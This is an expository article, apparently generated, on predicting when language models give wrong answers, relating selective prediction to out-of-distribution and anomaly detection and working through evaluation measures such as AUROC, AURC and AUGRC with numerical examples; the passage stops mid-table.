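# Predicting when language models fail: links to selective prediction, out-of-distribution detection and anomaly detection

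## Failure predictors and the fields they resemble

A failure predictor is a procedure that estimates whether a machine-learning model's output is wrong or will be wrong. Language models have made these procedures more urgent because the models' false answers often read as smoothly as their true ones. In the 1950s, engineers were already working out when a character-reading machine should decline to name a letter. Statisticians and computer-vision researchers later built their own methods for spotting cases that a model should not handle.

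Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant how many days she has to return a pair of headphones, and the language model behind the assistant writes "30 days". Before the reply is sent, a program combines the probabilities the model gave to the words in the reply into one score, say 0.62. The score is below the shop's threshold of 0.80, so the program withholds the reply and passes the question to an employee. This stops a false answer if the real limit is 14 days, but wastes a minute of the employee's time if it is 30.

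The 0.62 is a confidence score, a number meant to be higher for correct outputs than for failures. Withholding the reply is abstention, whether the system then refuses or passes the case to a person or another model. A failure is an output that is wrong by the task's own standard, such as a false answer or a program that does not pass its tests. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, also covers refusals on grounds of safety or human values. Its framework would call for refusing to give accurate instructions for making a poison, but such instructions are not a failure in the sense used here.

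### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. The vector that a token has at a given layer is its hidden state. From the last token's hidden state at the top layer, the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

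pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If there are only three candidate tokens, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The program running the model picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to these probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and repeats the computation until it picks a token that marks the end of the text.

Because softmax uses exponentials, modest changes in the logits can cause large changes in the probabilities. For example, raising the top logit from 5 to 6 lifts that token's probability to about 0.95. The probabilities also describe which token comes next, so "30 days", "thirty days" and "a month" split the probability of what the customer would take as one answer. Any score built from these probabilities is therefore an indirect measure of whether the answer is true.

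### What a failure predictor can look at

Some predictors use only the question, while others use both the question and the model's answer. Wen and colleagues distinguish the two in their notation, writing a(x) for how answerable a query x is and c(x, y) for the model's confidence in a particular response y. Earlier, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question, and distinguished this from P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct.

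A question-only predictor saves the compute needed to generate an answer and can send a hard question straight to a stronger model. But it must give every attempt at a question the same score, even if the model gets three out of five right. A predictor that reads the answer might be able to tell the right attempts from the wrong ones.

How much a predictor gains from seeing the model's answer depends on whether the predictor has been trained. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A problem counted as within the model's ability if at least one of five attempts was correct. Each method's score was its macro F1, which averages accuracy-like scores for the "can solve" and "cannot solve" classes and reaches 1 for perfect decisions. Untrained methods that saw only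 the question scored at most 0.57. Using the lowest token probability in one generated answer scored 0.76, and measuring agreement among five answers scored 0.78. The model itself scored 0.80 after being trained with reinforcement learning to decide before answering, though it wrote about 150 tokens of reasoning and verdict per question. The "at least one of five" label also suits a question-only method better than a method for judging a single answer.

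Failure predictors differ in the access they need as well as in when they can run. A score computed from token probabilities requires logits or probabilities, which some providers do not release. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, requires access to the model's internals. Someone who receives only text can still ask the model how sure it is, or sample several answers and check whether they agree, though sampling takes more compute than generating one answer. Timing and access vary independently. For example, a probe can read the hidden states of a question before any answer exists, while a text-only method can compare five finished answers.

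### The neighbouring fields

Selective prediction and misclassification detection both aim to predict failure. In selective prediction, a model answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold. Misclassification detection, the most closely related task, tests whether a score separates a trained classifier's right predictions from its wrong ones, without requiring any decision based on that score.

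The other fields are concerned with where an input came from or how unusual it is. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs drawn from a different distribution than a reference set, usually the training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and should reject it instead of choosing the nearest dish. Anomaly detection flags inputs that depart from what its designers have defined in advance as normal. The survey's example is a "not-hotdog detector", which has to recognise that a steak or a cat is not a hotdog but doesn't have to identify either. Factory inspection works the same way, treating sound products as normal and defects as anomalies.

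Novelty detection is harder to define because the surveys distinguish it from anomaly detection in different ways. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) separates the two by their training data. Novelty detection assumes that all of the data is normal, while anomaly detection accepts unfiltered data that may contain a few abnormal cases. Yang, Zhou and colleagues give more weight to purpose, since novelty detection treats an unfamiliar case as something to learn from and anomaly detection treats it as a likely error or fraud. According to both surveys, researchers use the two names interchangeably. The definition by training data is more useful here because a designer can use it to decide what data to collect. Outlier detection has no separate training stage, so the method receives the whole dataset at once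 and picks out the members that do not fit the majority.

| Field | Input | Label it tries to predict | Data it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | An input and the model's prediction for it | Wrong or right, followed by a choice to answer or abstain | Task examples with known answers, plus a held-out calibration set for the threshold |
| Misclassification detection | An input and a trained classifier's output | Wrong or right | Sometimes nothing beyond the classifier; otherwise examples with known outcomes |
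| OOD detection | An input, often with the classifier's logits or hidden states | From the reference distribution or from another | The training data, usually with class labels; some methods add example outliers |
| Anomaly detection | An input | Normal or anomalous | Mostly normal data, possibly with a few unmarked anomalies |
| Novelty detection | An input | Familiar or new | Data assumed to be all normal |
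| Outlier detection | A whole dataset | Member of the majority or outlier | The same dataset |

Only the top two rows list the model's correctness as the label, and whether a question is familiar doesn't determine whether the model answers it correctly.

### Answering selectively

The reject option goes back to character recognition. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rejection rule and derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

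Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer, and ε for a rejection. If the likeliest class has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the rule is to reject whenever 1 − p is greater than ε. If the designer sets ε to 0.2, the system answers when p is at least 0.8.

Chow's rule assumes that the designer knows the true probability distributions in full. A later paper, *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A language model's probabilities are also estimates, so the threshold of 0.8 from Chow's formula isn't reliable when applied to raw token probabilities.

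The vocabulary that most researchers now use comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They describe a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), in which f makes predictions and g decides whether to let them out. In the deterministic case:

(f, g)(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 1, and abstain if g(x) = 0

In practice g is usually a confidence score s with a threshold τ, so that g(x) = 1 when s(x) > τ. For a language model, f(x) is the generated answer, and s may look at the question, the answer or the model's internals. Two quantities describe how the pair behaves. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers:

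φ(f, g) = E[g(X)]

Selective risk is the average loss among the answers it gives:

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / φ(f, g)

Here E is the average over inputs X and their correct labels Y, and ℓ is the loss. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given.

El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that a learner can avoid all errors by abstaining on some inputs, under the strong assumptions that the labels contain no noise and that one of finitely many candidate classifiers is perfect. The learner keeps every candidate that fits its m training examples and abstains whenever any two of them disagree. The perfect candidate is always among those kept, so any answer they all agree on must be right. The share of inputs the learner abstains on shrinks in proportion to 1/m. For linear classifiers, of which there are infinitely many, El-Yaniv and Wiener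 constructed a distribution on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must abstain on every input. Language models are far from the finite, noise-free case, and only the notation and the trade-off between coverage and risk have carried over to them.

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) justifies the common practice of thresholding a score, which El-Yaniv and Wiener's perfect learner does not do. The paper assumes that the distribution is known and compares three goals: minimise total loss when each rejection adds a set loss, maximise coverage given a ceiling on selective risk, or minimise selective risk given a floor on coverage. All three lead to the same strategy. It ranks inputs by their expected loss, accepts those below a cut-off and, where needed, accepts inputs exactly at the cut-off at random with a set probability. The score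 therefore only has to put inputs in the right order and does not have to be a probability.

Ten answers are enough to see how this works. Rank them from most to least confident, and suppose that the answers at ranks 6, 9 and 10 are wrong. Lowering the threshold lets more of them through:

| Answers given | Coverage | Wrong answers among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
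| Top 6 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| Top 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| Top 9 | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| All 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Selective risk rises with the error at rank 6, then falls between 60% and 80% coverage because the answers at ranks 7 and 8 are correct. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverage levels.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of a ranking without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. When failures are the positives, low confidence has to count as a high score. Seven correct and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The wrong answer at rank 6 is below five of the correct ones, and those at ranks 9 and 10 are below all seven. So 19 pairs are in the right order,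 and the AUROC is 19/21, or 0.905. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

### One softmax score for two problems

Research on detecting unusual inputs developed separately. Salehi and colleagues trace it to a 1969 definition of an outlier as a case that seems "to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". The definition doesn't specify how to measure deviation or how much counts as "markedly", and later methods differ on both points. One-class methods learn a boundary around normal examples and flag whatever falls outside. Because they train without abnormal examples, a model can fit its training data perfectly by classifying every input as normal. Salehi and colleagues report this collapse in a neural-network method that scores inputs by their distance from the centre of a sphere, when it is trained for too long.

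Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, connected error detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection by using the same score for both. The score is the probability of the predicted class, which is the largest softmax output and which any softmax classifier already produces. In separate tests, they used a low value to flag likely errors and OOD inputs.

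The score worked better than its simplicity might suggest. It separated correct from incorrect classifications with an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. It also separated CIFAR-100 images from pictures of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 0.91, with the OOD inputs as positives.

The results on text were more uneven. For a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews, the AUROC was 0.82 for detecting its own errors and 0.95 for detecting reviews of consumer products, which were OOD. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, the order was reversed, with 0.89 for errors and 0.75 for posts on subjects left out of its training. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.96 for errors, 0.80 for words from tweets and 0.61 for words from weblogs, which are closer in style to newspaper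 prose than tweets are. The same score could therefore be used for both tasks, but good performance on one did not guarantee good performance on the other.

Two papers from 2017 both started from an ordinary trained image classifier but used different benchmarks and measures of success. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input before computing the softmax score. ODIN beat the baseline at OOD detection by a wide margin. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv used a trained network's confidence to build a classifier that abstains as often as needed to keep errors below a level the user sets.

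Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) objected to this separation in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They compared methods from the different fields on the task most of them claim to serve, catching a classifier's errors. Across a range of image datasets, the plain softmax score performed best overall, ahead of more elaborate methods developed over several years. They tested only image classifiers with a fixed list of classes, so the result may not hold for models that write free text. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that methods now often apply OOD scores to failure prediction, but most evaluations still treat OOD detection and failure prediction separately.

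### Ranking and calibration

Scores can rank answers well without being calibrated. A score is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of answers marked 0.8 are correct. Suppose the ten answers above had scores of 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.90. The AUROC would still be 0.905, and a threshold of 0.945 would still accept the first five answers, all correct. But the scores would average 0.945, while only seven of the ten answers are right. If every answer scored 0.70 instead, the stated probability would match the frequency exactly, but the AUROC would drop to 0.5 and no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones.

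Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifiers were overconfident. On handwritten digits, wrong predictions had an average probability of 86%, and a digit classifier given random noise identified it as a digit with 91% "confidence". They attributed these figures partly to the exponentials in softmax. The score still ranked errors well on the digits because correct predictions had even higher probabilities.

Whether a system needs good ranking or good calibration depends on how its score is used. Ranking matters most when a team has a calibration set, meaning held-out questions with known answers, because the team can choose a threshold by checking the errors above it. Calibration becomes necessary when the score is treated as a probability, as it is in Chow's rule or as a doctor might treat "90% sure" beside a diagnosis. Jaeger and colleagues complain that research on predictive uncertainty tends to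 blur the two, since its usual measures reward ranking and calibration together and don't show which one has improved.

A model can attempt about the right share of problems and still be useless at predicting which ones it will fail. In Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues' experiments, one version of Qwen3-4B, trained on explanations from a stronger model, chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. Its decisions about whether to attempt individual problems were right 79.0% of the time, compared with 81.8% if it had attempted every problem.

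## Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs are different targets

A language model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly and a familiar one wrongly. An OOD detector and a failure predictor should therefore produce different results on many questions. The table gives an example of each combination of familiarity and correctness for a general-purpose model, where "familiar" means that the question resembles text in the model's training data.

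| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar question** | Asked for the capital of France, the model writes "Paris". | Asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, the model writes that you may develop arthritis. |
| **Unfamiliar question** | Told that every florp is a mibbet and that Tavi is a florp, the model concludes that Tavi is a mibbet. | Asked who won a town's election last week, a model trained two years ago names the previous mayor. |

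The arthritis answer came from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) recorded it in *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. They call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely under the model's training data. GPT-3 also gave 1,241 × 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643, but they attributed that error to poor learning of multiplication. A model that learns its training data better should make fewer multiplication errors but repeat more popular myths. The largest models they tested were indeed generally the least truthful.

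The best model in those tests was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. The questions were deliberately hard, and more than half had passed a filter that removed questions GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The 58% therefore doesn't indicate how accurate the model is on ordinary questions.

More recent work has found familiar errors outside such sets of myths. According to *Popular but Wrong* (2025), about 40% to 70% of the names that models gave in wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones. For example, a model that doesn't know who directed a film may name a better-known director. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary statistical pressures in training produce such errors whenever a model can't tell false statements from facts.

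Some of these errors also come with high confidence. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can state falsehoods with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of the errors models made despite having the correct knowledge were high-certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Flagging low-confidence answers would miss these high-certainty errors, just as flagging unfamiliar inputs would miss the arthritis answer.

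### What a perfect OOD detector would achieve

Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions and does worse on the unfamiliar ones:

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 familiar | 720 | 80 | 10% |
| 200 unfamiliar | 120 | 80 | 40% |
| All 1,000 | 840 | 160 | 16% |

A perfect OOD detector withholds the answers to all 200 unfamiliar questions and releases the other 800. This cuts the error rate among released answers from 16% to 10%, but it withholds 120 correct answers and releases 80 wrong ones. A perfect failure predictor withholds only the 160 wrong answers, so it reaches zero error at 84% coverage, compared with 80% coverage for the OOD detector.

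The OOD detector has an AUROC of only 0.68 when failures are the positives. There are 160 × 840 = 134,400 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. In 80 × 720 = 57,600 of them, the wrong answer is to an unfamiliar question and the right answer is to a familiar one, so the detector ranks the pair correctly. In another 67,200 pairs, both questions are familiar or both are unfamiliar, so the detector gives them equal scores and each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (57,600 + 33,600) / 134,400, or about 0.68. Better OOD detection can't raise it, because the same detector would already have an AUROC of 1 if OOD inputs were the positives.

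The result depends on how much harder the unfamiliar questions are. If the model did equally well on both kinds, the detector's AUROC for failures would be 0.5. If the model got all 200 unfamiliar questions wrong, the AUROC would be 0.86 and the detector would discard no correct answers, but it would still miss the 80 errors on familiar questions.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, did a similar calculation with real image classifiers. They simulated a perfect OOD detector using the known labels, then counted how many classification errors it caught across 27 OOD datasets and two networks. When the OOD images all came from new classes, which the classifier could not get right, the detector still caught less than 93% of all errors in the median experiment, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. When the researchers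 had instead brightened, blurred or pixelated the images, or altered them to fool the classifier, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) found similar evidence in text generation when they tested OOD detectors on translation and dialogue models in *RAINPROOF*. They gave translation models either a language close to the one used in training, such as Catalan instead of Spanish, or medical or legal text. Detectors could remove inputs the model translated well and keep ones it translated badly, which lowered the system's performance. Their own detector, which uses the model's token probabilities, removed most of the OOD inputs and improved performance on the task. How much the two targets differ in practice therefore depends partly on the detector.

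### Testing against a substitute label

Many papers on OOD detection say they aim to catch a classifier's errors but test only whether a method can detect inputs from outside the training distribution. Jaeger and colleagues object that these tests replace the failure label with an "outlier label". An input's outlier label is the same for every classifier, even though different classifiers fail on different inputs.

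Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that tells apes from bears. It may correctly identify an ape of a breed missing from its training data, and whether that photograph counts as an outlier is a matter of opinion. It may also mistake a familiar kind of ape for a bear. That photograph counts as an inlier, so a method scores better on the usual test by accepting it. The researchers make an exception for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier whose errors need to be detected.

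Research on selective prediction has a different gap, since most of its tests use inputs similar to the training data. One exception is a 2020 study by Kamath, Jia and Liang of question answering on unfamiliar domains.

Jaeger and colleagues' own comparison, in which the plain softmax score did best overall, used a benchmark called FD-Shifts, which they built from six image datasets. They tested the following scores:

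- the largest softmax probability, and the entropy of the softmax output, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes;
- the largest logit;
- averages over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout;
- scores from networks with extra training to estimate their own confidence;
- the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's hidden features are from those of the training classes.

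Some test images resembled the training data. Others showed new sub-classes of a known class, had one of 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, or belonged to entirely new classes. The table compares the softmax probability with the Mahalanobis distance, both with a vision transformer as the classifier. The figures are AURC values in per cent, and lower is better.

| Test images | Softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
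|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs like those in training | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| New sub-classes of known object classes (BREEDS) | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, with new classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100, with house numbers as new classes | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| House numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs as new classes | 5.3% | 4.9% |

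The softmax probability, either plain or averaged over dropout runs, was best or close to best in every test without new classes. Scores from OOD research, including the largest logit and the Mahalanobis distance, did best when the new images were very different from the training images.

The new-class tests favour OOD methods by design, because Jaeger and colleagues leave out the familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. Every remaining failure is an image from a new class, so the failure label and the outlier label are identical. A language model that writes free text is not limited to a fixed list of classes, so the correct answer is not ruled out when a question is unfamiliar. Such questions are therefore more like the sub-class and corruption tests, where the model may still be right.

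Earlier comparisons may even have understated how well the softmax score detects failures. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, probabilities very close to 1 can round to exactly 1, which erases the order among the most confident predictions. Jaeger and colleagues found that switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the score's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

### Confidence and distance do not identify OOD inputs

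Conversely, a score that predicts errors well may be poor at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that OOD detectors built on ordinary classifiers are fundamentally flawed because they don't measure the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Some instead measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and others measure whether the input's hidden features are far from those of the training data.

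Li and colleagues trained a network that recognised airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and the features it computed for the two animals overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Any other distance measure would have the same problem, because the features contain little information that distinguishes the two animals.

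A classifier can have low confidence on familiar inputs and high confidence on unfamiliar ones. For example, a photograph that shows several objects may leave it unsure which label to choose, even though the photograph comes from the same collection as the training images. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the familiar inputs, confidence scores separated them from out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

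One test on text used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Thresholds on its uncertainty scores were set to accept 95% of inputs from its own dataset. The same thresholds accepted more than 95% of inputs from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, two other datasets. A random score would have accepted about 95% of each. But SNLI poses the same task as BART's training data, so BART's confident answers there could well have been correct. Confidence could therefore be useless for detecting SNLI inputs as OOD and still predict wrong answers reasonably well.

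A language model assigns a probability to text, so one might expect it to avoid the problem by flagging whatever it finds improbable. Li and colleagues explain why this isn't sufficient. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is OOD increases with the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

where p(x) is its probability density under the familiar distribution. Knowing p(x) alone doesn't determine the ratio. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then exp(2x − 2). The value −2 has a lower density under the familiar curve than 1.5 does (0.054 against 0.130), so a detector based on density would flag −2 first. Yet −2 is about 400 times as probable under the familiar curve as under the OOD one, while 1.5 is 2.7 times as probable under the OOD curve. To choose correctly, the detector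 needs some information about what OOD inputs are like.

Larger models and more data helped, but only slowly. To estimate the best result any feature-based method could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on both familiar and OOD images. Even with DINOv2, a large vision model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a hard test. They also tried outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on example outliers. This improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. Making a language model less confident on unusual inputs might likewise make it worse at answering them.

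### Reasons to detect unfamiliar inputs anyway

Guérin and colleagues (2022) conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. But it may make sense to reject an input even when the model would handle it correctly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin (2026), treats OOD detection and error detection as complementary.

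Its example is a network that finds the runway in images taken as an aircraft lands. Two monitors run before the network. One checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the conditions for which engineers designed the system. The other checks whether simple properties of the image, such as brightness, are within the range of the training images. A third monitor checks the network's final-layer values for signs that its prediction is wrong.

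The position monitor should reject an image from outside the approved approach even if the network would have found the runway. It follows explicit rules, which engineers can verify and certify. An online shop's assistant might need a similar rule for a question about the dose of a medicine. The shop has good reason to pass that question to a person whether or not the model would answer correctly.

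Unfamiliar inputs also matter because nobody has checked the confidence score on them. Suppose the team in the example of 1,000 questions had measured errors only on familiar questions. It would expect an error rate of 10% but get 16%. If a perfect OOD detector held back the unfamiliar questions, the answers sent out would have the expected 10% error rate. The detector can also show, before anyone marks the new answers, that the mix of questions has changed. A failure predictor tested only on familiar questions may not reveal the change, since its scores may become unreliable when the mix changes.

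This is a good reason to use OOD detection alongside a failure predictor, but only if the detector works. The dogs that Li and colleagues' network could not distinguish from cats would have passed the detector, with confidence scores that had not been tested on dogs.

### Choosing what counts as familiar

All of these comparisons assume that someone can tell which inputs are in distribution. This is hard even for images. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. Nothing in the images indicated the step at which they became OOD. They write that, strictly speaking, only the training examples are unambiguously in distribution.

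The problem is worse for a language model trained on much of the web, because almost any ordinary question resembles something in its training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on simple stories that were unlikely to contain typing errors, then adding errors to the test stories. Typing errors were out of distribution for that model, but they would be familiar to a model trained on web pages.

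Researchers can also compare test material with the training data directly. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, estimated that its OOD images overlapped with the training data by no more than 5% for at least 90% of open models. Outsiders can't inspect the training data of closed models, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

Broad training does not eliminate distribution shift. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that a language model's performance can drop abruptly when the input is in another language or uses highly specialised jargon. But the term "out of distribution" (OOD) is vague unless the reference set is stated. The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines OOD detection as identifying departures from the training distribution "or expected operational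 domain", two reference sets that can be very different.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant in Catalan about returning headphones. The question is familiar relative to a web corpus that includes plenty of Catalan, but OOD relative to the English customer chats on which the shop fine-tuned (further trained) the model. If the shop opened a branch in Barcelona last spring, the question may also be familiar relative to last month's messages.

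| Reference set | What a detector could flag | What it would tend to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Facts, languages and formats that are rare or absent in the corpus | Widely repeated falsehoods, and common web topics that the system was never meant to handle |
| Fine-tuning data | Questions outside the task or subject for which a team adapted the model | Hard or ambiguous questions within that task |
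| Deployment traffic | Changes in what users send, such as a new language, product or type of attack | Kinds of question that the model already gets wrong regularly |

Of the three, the pretraining corpus is the most informative about what a model could have learned. *Popular but Wrong* found that a model's accuracy on a question was most strongly correlated with how often the things named in the question and the correct answer occurred together. But models can get a fact wrong even when it is in the corpus. *HALoGEN* (2025) traced models' false statements back to their pretraining data and sorted them into three types. In the first, the data contained the correct fact. In the second, it contained a false version or one that misled out of context. In the third, it contained neither a correct nor an incorrect version. Only the third type involves the kind of unfamiliarity that an OOD detector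 relies on.

Fine-tuning data is easier to use because the team that adapted the model usually has it. It gives a clear reference when the model has one narrow job, such as translating from Spanish. A detector can then flag Catalan sentences or medical terms, even if the pretraining corpus contained many of both. A general chat assistant's fine-tuning data covers many tasks, so the reference becomes vague again.

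Deployment traffic is the closest match to what the system has to handle, but it keeps changing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a language model's outputs influence its users, who then change their prompts. It also argues that the target distribution includes goals and ways of interacting as well as text. If the shop starts letting its assistant issue refunds, a customer's message may match last month's word for word even though the task is new. A detector that compares only text would not flag the message.

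None of these reference sets takes account of whether the model's answers were right, but a team can remove the inputs that the model got wrong. Guérin and colleagues tested this on a detector that draws boundaries around the features of its training images. After they removed the images the classifier had misclassified, the share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77% on average, while the share of alarms that were real errors stayed at about 68%. The gain was small, perhaps because the classifiers made few mistakes on their training data. One had misclassified only 127 of 50,000 images. A shop could likewise keep only the questions from its traffic that the assistant had answered correctly, but an employee would first have to check the answers.

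## How failure predictors are measured

Papers on OOD detection usually report AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% detection. Papers on selective prediction report AURC, or coverage at a fixed error rate. Research on language models often uses AUROC or the prediction-rejection ratio. These measures can rank two predictors differently. The ten answers from earlier, ranked by confidence and wrong at ranks 6, 9 and 10, can show how.

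### The common measures

The ten answers have an AUROC of 0.905 with failures as the positives. AUROC depends only on how the right and wrong answers are ordered, so it doesn't show how common failures are.

The false-positive rate at 95% detection is measured at a single threshold, set to catch at least 95% of the positives. If the three failures are the positives, the threshold has to catch all three. The system then withholds ranks 6 to 10, including two of the seven right answers, for a rate of 2/7, or 29%. OOD papers often treat familiar inputs as the positives, so their false positives are the OOD inputs that the system accepts. If right answers are the positives here, the system has to accept all seven, which means accepting everything down to rank 8, including one of the three failures, for a rate of 33%. A paper therefore has to state which class is positive. Neither version shows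 how many right answers are withheld for each failure caught, and that number can be large when failures are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 answers were wrong, a rate of 29% would mean withholding about 280 right answers to catch those 10.

Coverage at a fixed error rate is closer to what someone running a system needs to know. If the shop tolerates errors in 15% of the replies it sends, it can release the top eight answers, one of which (12.5%) is wrong. If it tolerates only 10%, it can release the top five. In a small test, one answer can change coverage a great deal.

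AURC avoids choosing an error rate by averaging selective risk over every coverage level:

AURC = (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10) / 10 = 0.096

*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists AUROC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve as typical measures of ranking. When each answer is either right or wrong, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve is 1 minus AURC, or 0.904 here.

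Some outputs, such as translations, are better or worse rather than right or wrong. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) handles them by using average quality in place of the error rate. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, define it as

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

Each A is the area under a curve that shows the average quality of the remaining outputs as the system rejects more outputs. For A_score, the system rejects outputs in the order given by the score, for A_random in random order, and for A_perfect from worst to best. A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than random, and a negative value is worse than random. For the ten answers, the areas are 0.904, 0.700 and 0.935, so the PRR is 0.87. When each answer is either right or wrong, PRR is AURC on a different scale.

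### How much one confident error should count

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, accept selective risk as a measure for a system with a fixed threshold. They object to averaging it over all thresholds, because the average gives too much weight to errors at high confidence. A wrong answer at rank r among N answers adds

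(1/N) · (1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/N)

to AURC. Among ten answers, an error adds 0.010 at rank 10, 0.193 at rank 2 and 0.293 at rank 1. Moving an error from second place to first costs about as much as moving one from tenth place to fourth.

Their alternative starts from generalized risk, which is the share of all inputs that the system both answers and gets wrong. When the shop releases its top six answers and one is wrong, selective risk is 1/6, but generalized risk is 1/10 because the four withheld answers still count in the total. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) averages this over all coverage levels:

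AUGRC = (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 10 = 0.080

An error at rank r now adds (N − r + 1)/N², so moving an error up one rank always adds 0.01. Lower is better, as with AURC.

The two measures can disagree about which ranking is better. Both of the rankings below contain three wrong answers out of ten:

| | Wrong at ranks 1, 9 and 10 | Wrong at ranks 4, 5 and 6 | Random order, on average |
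|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (failures positive) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
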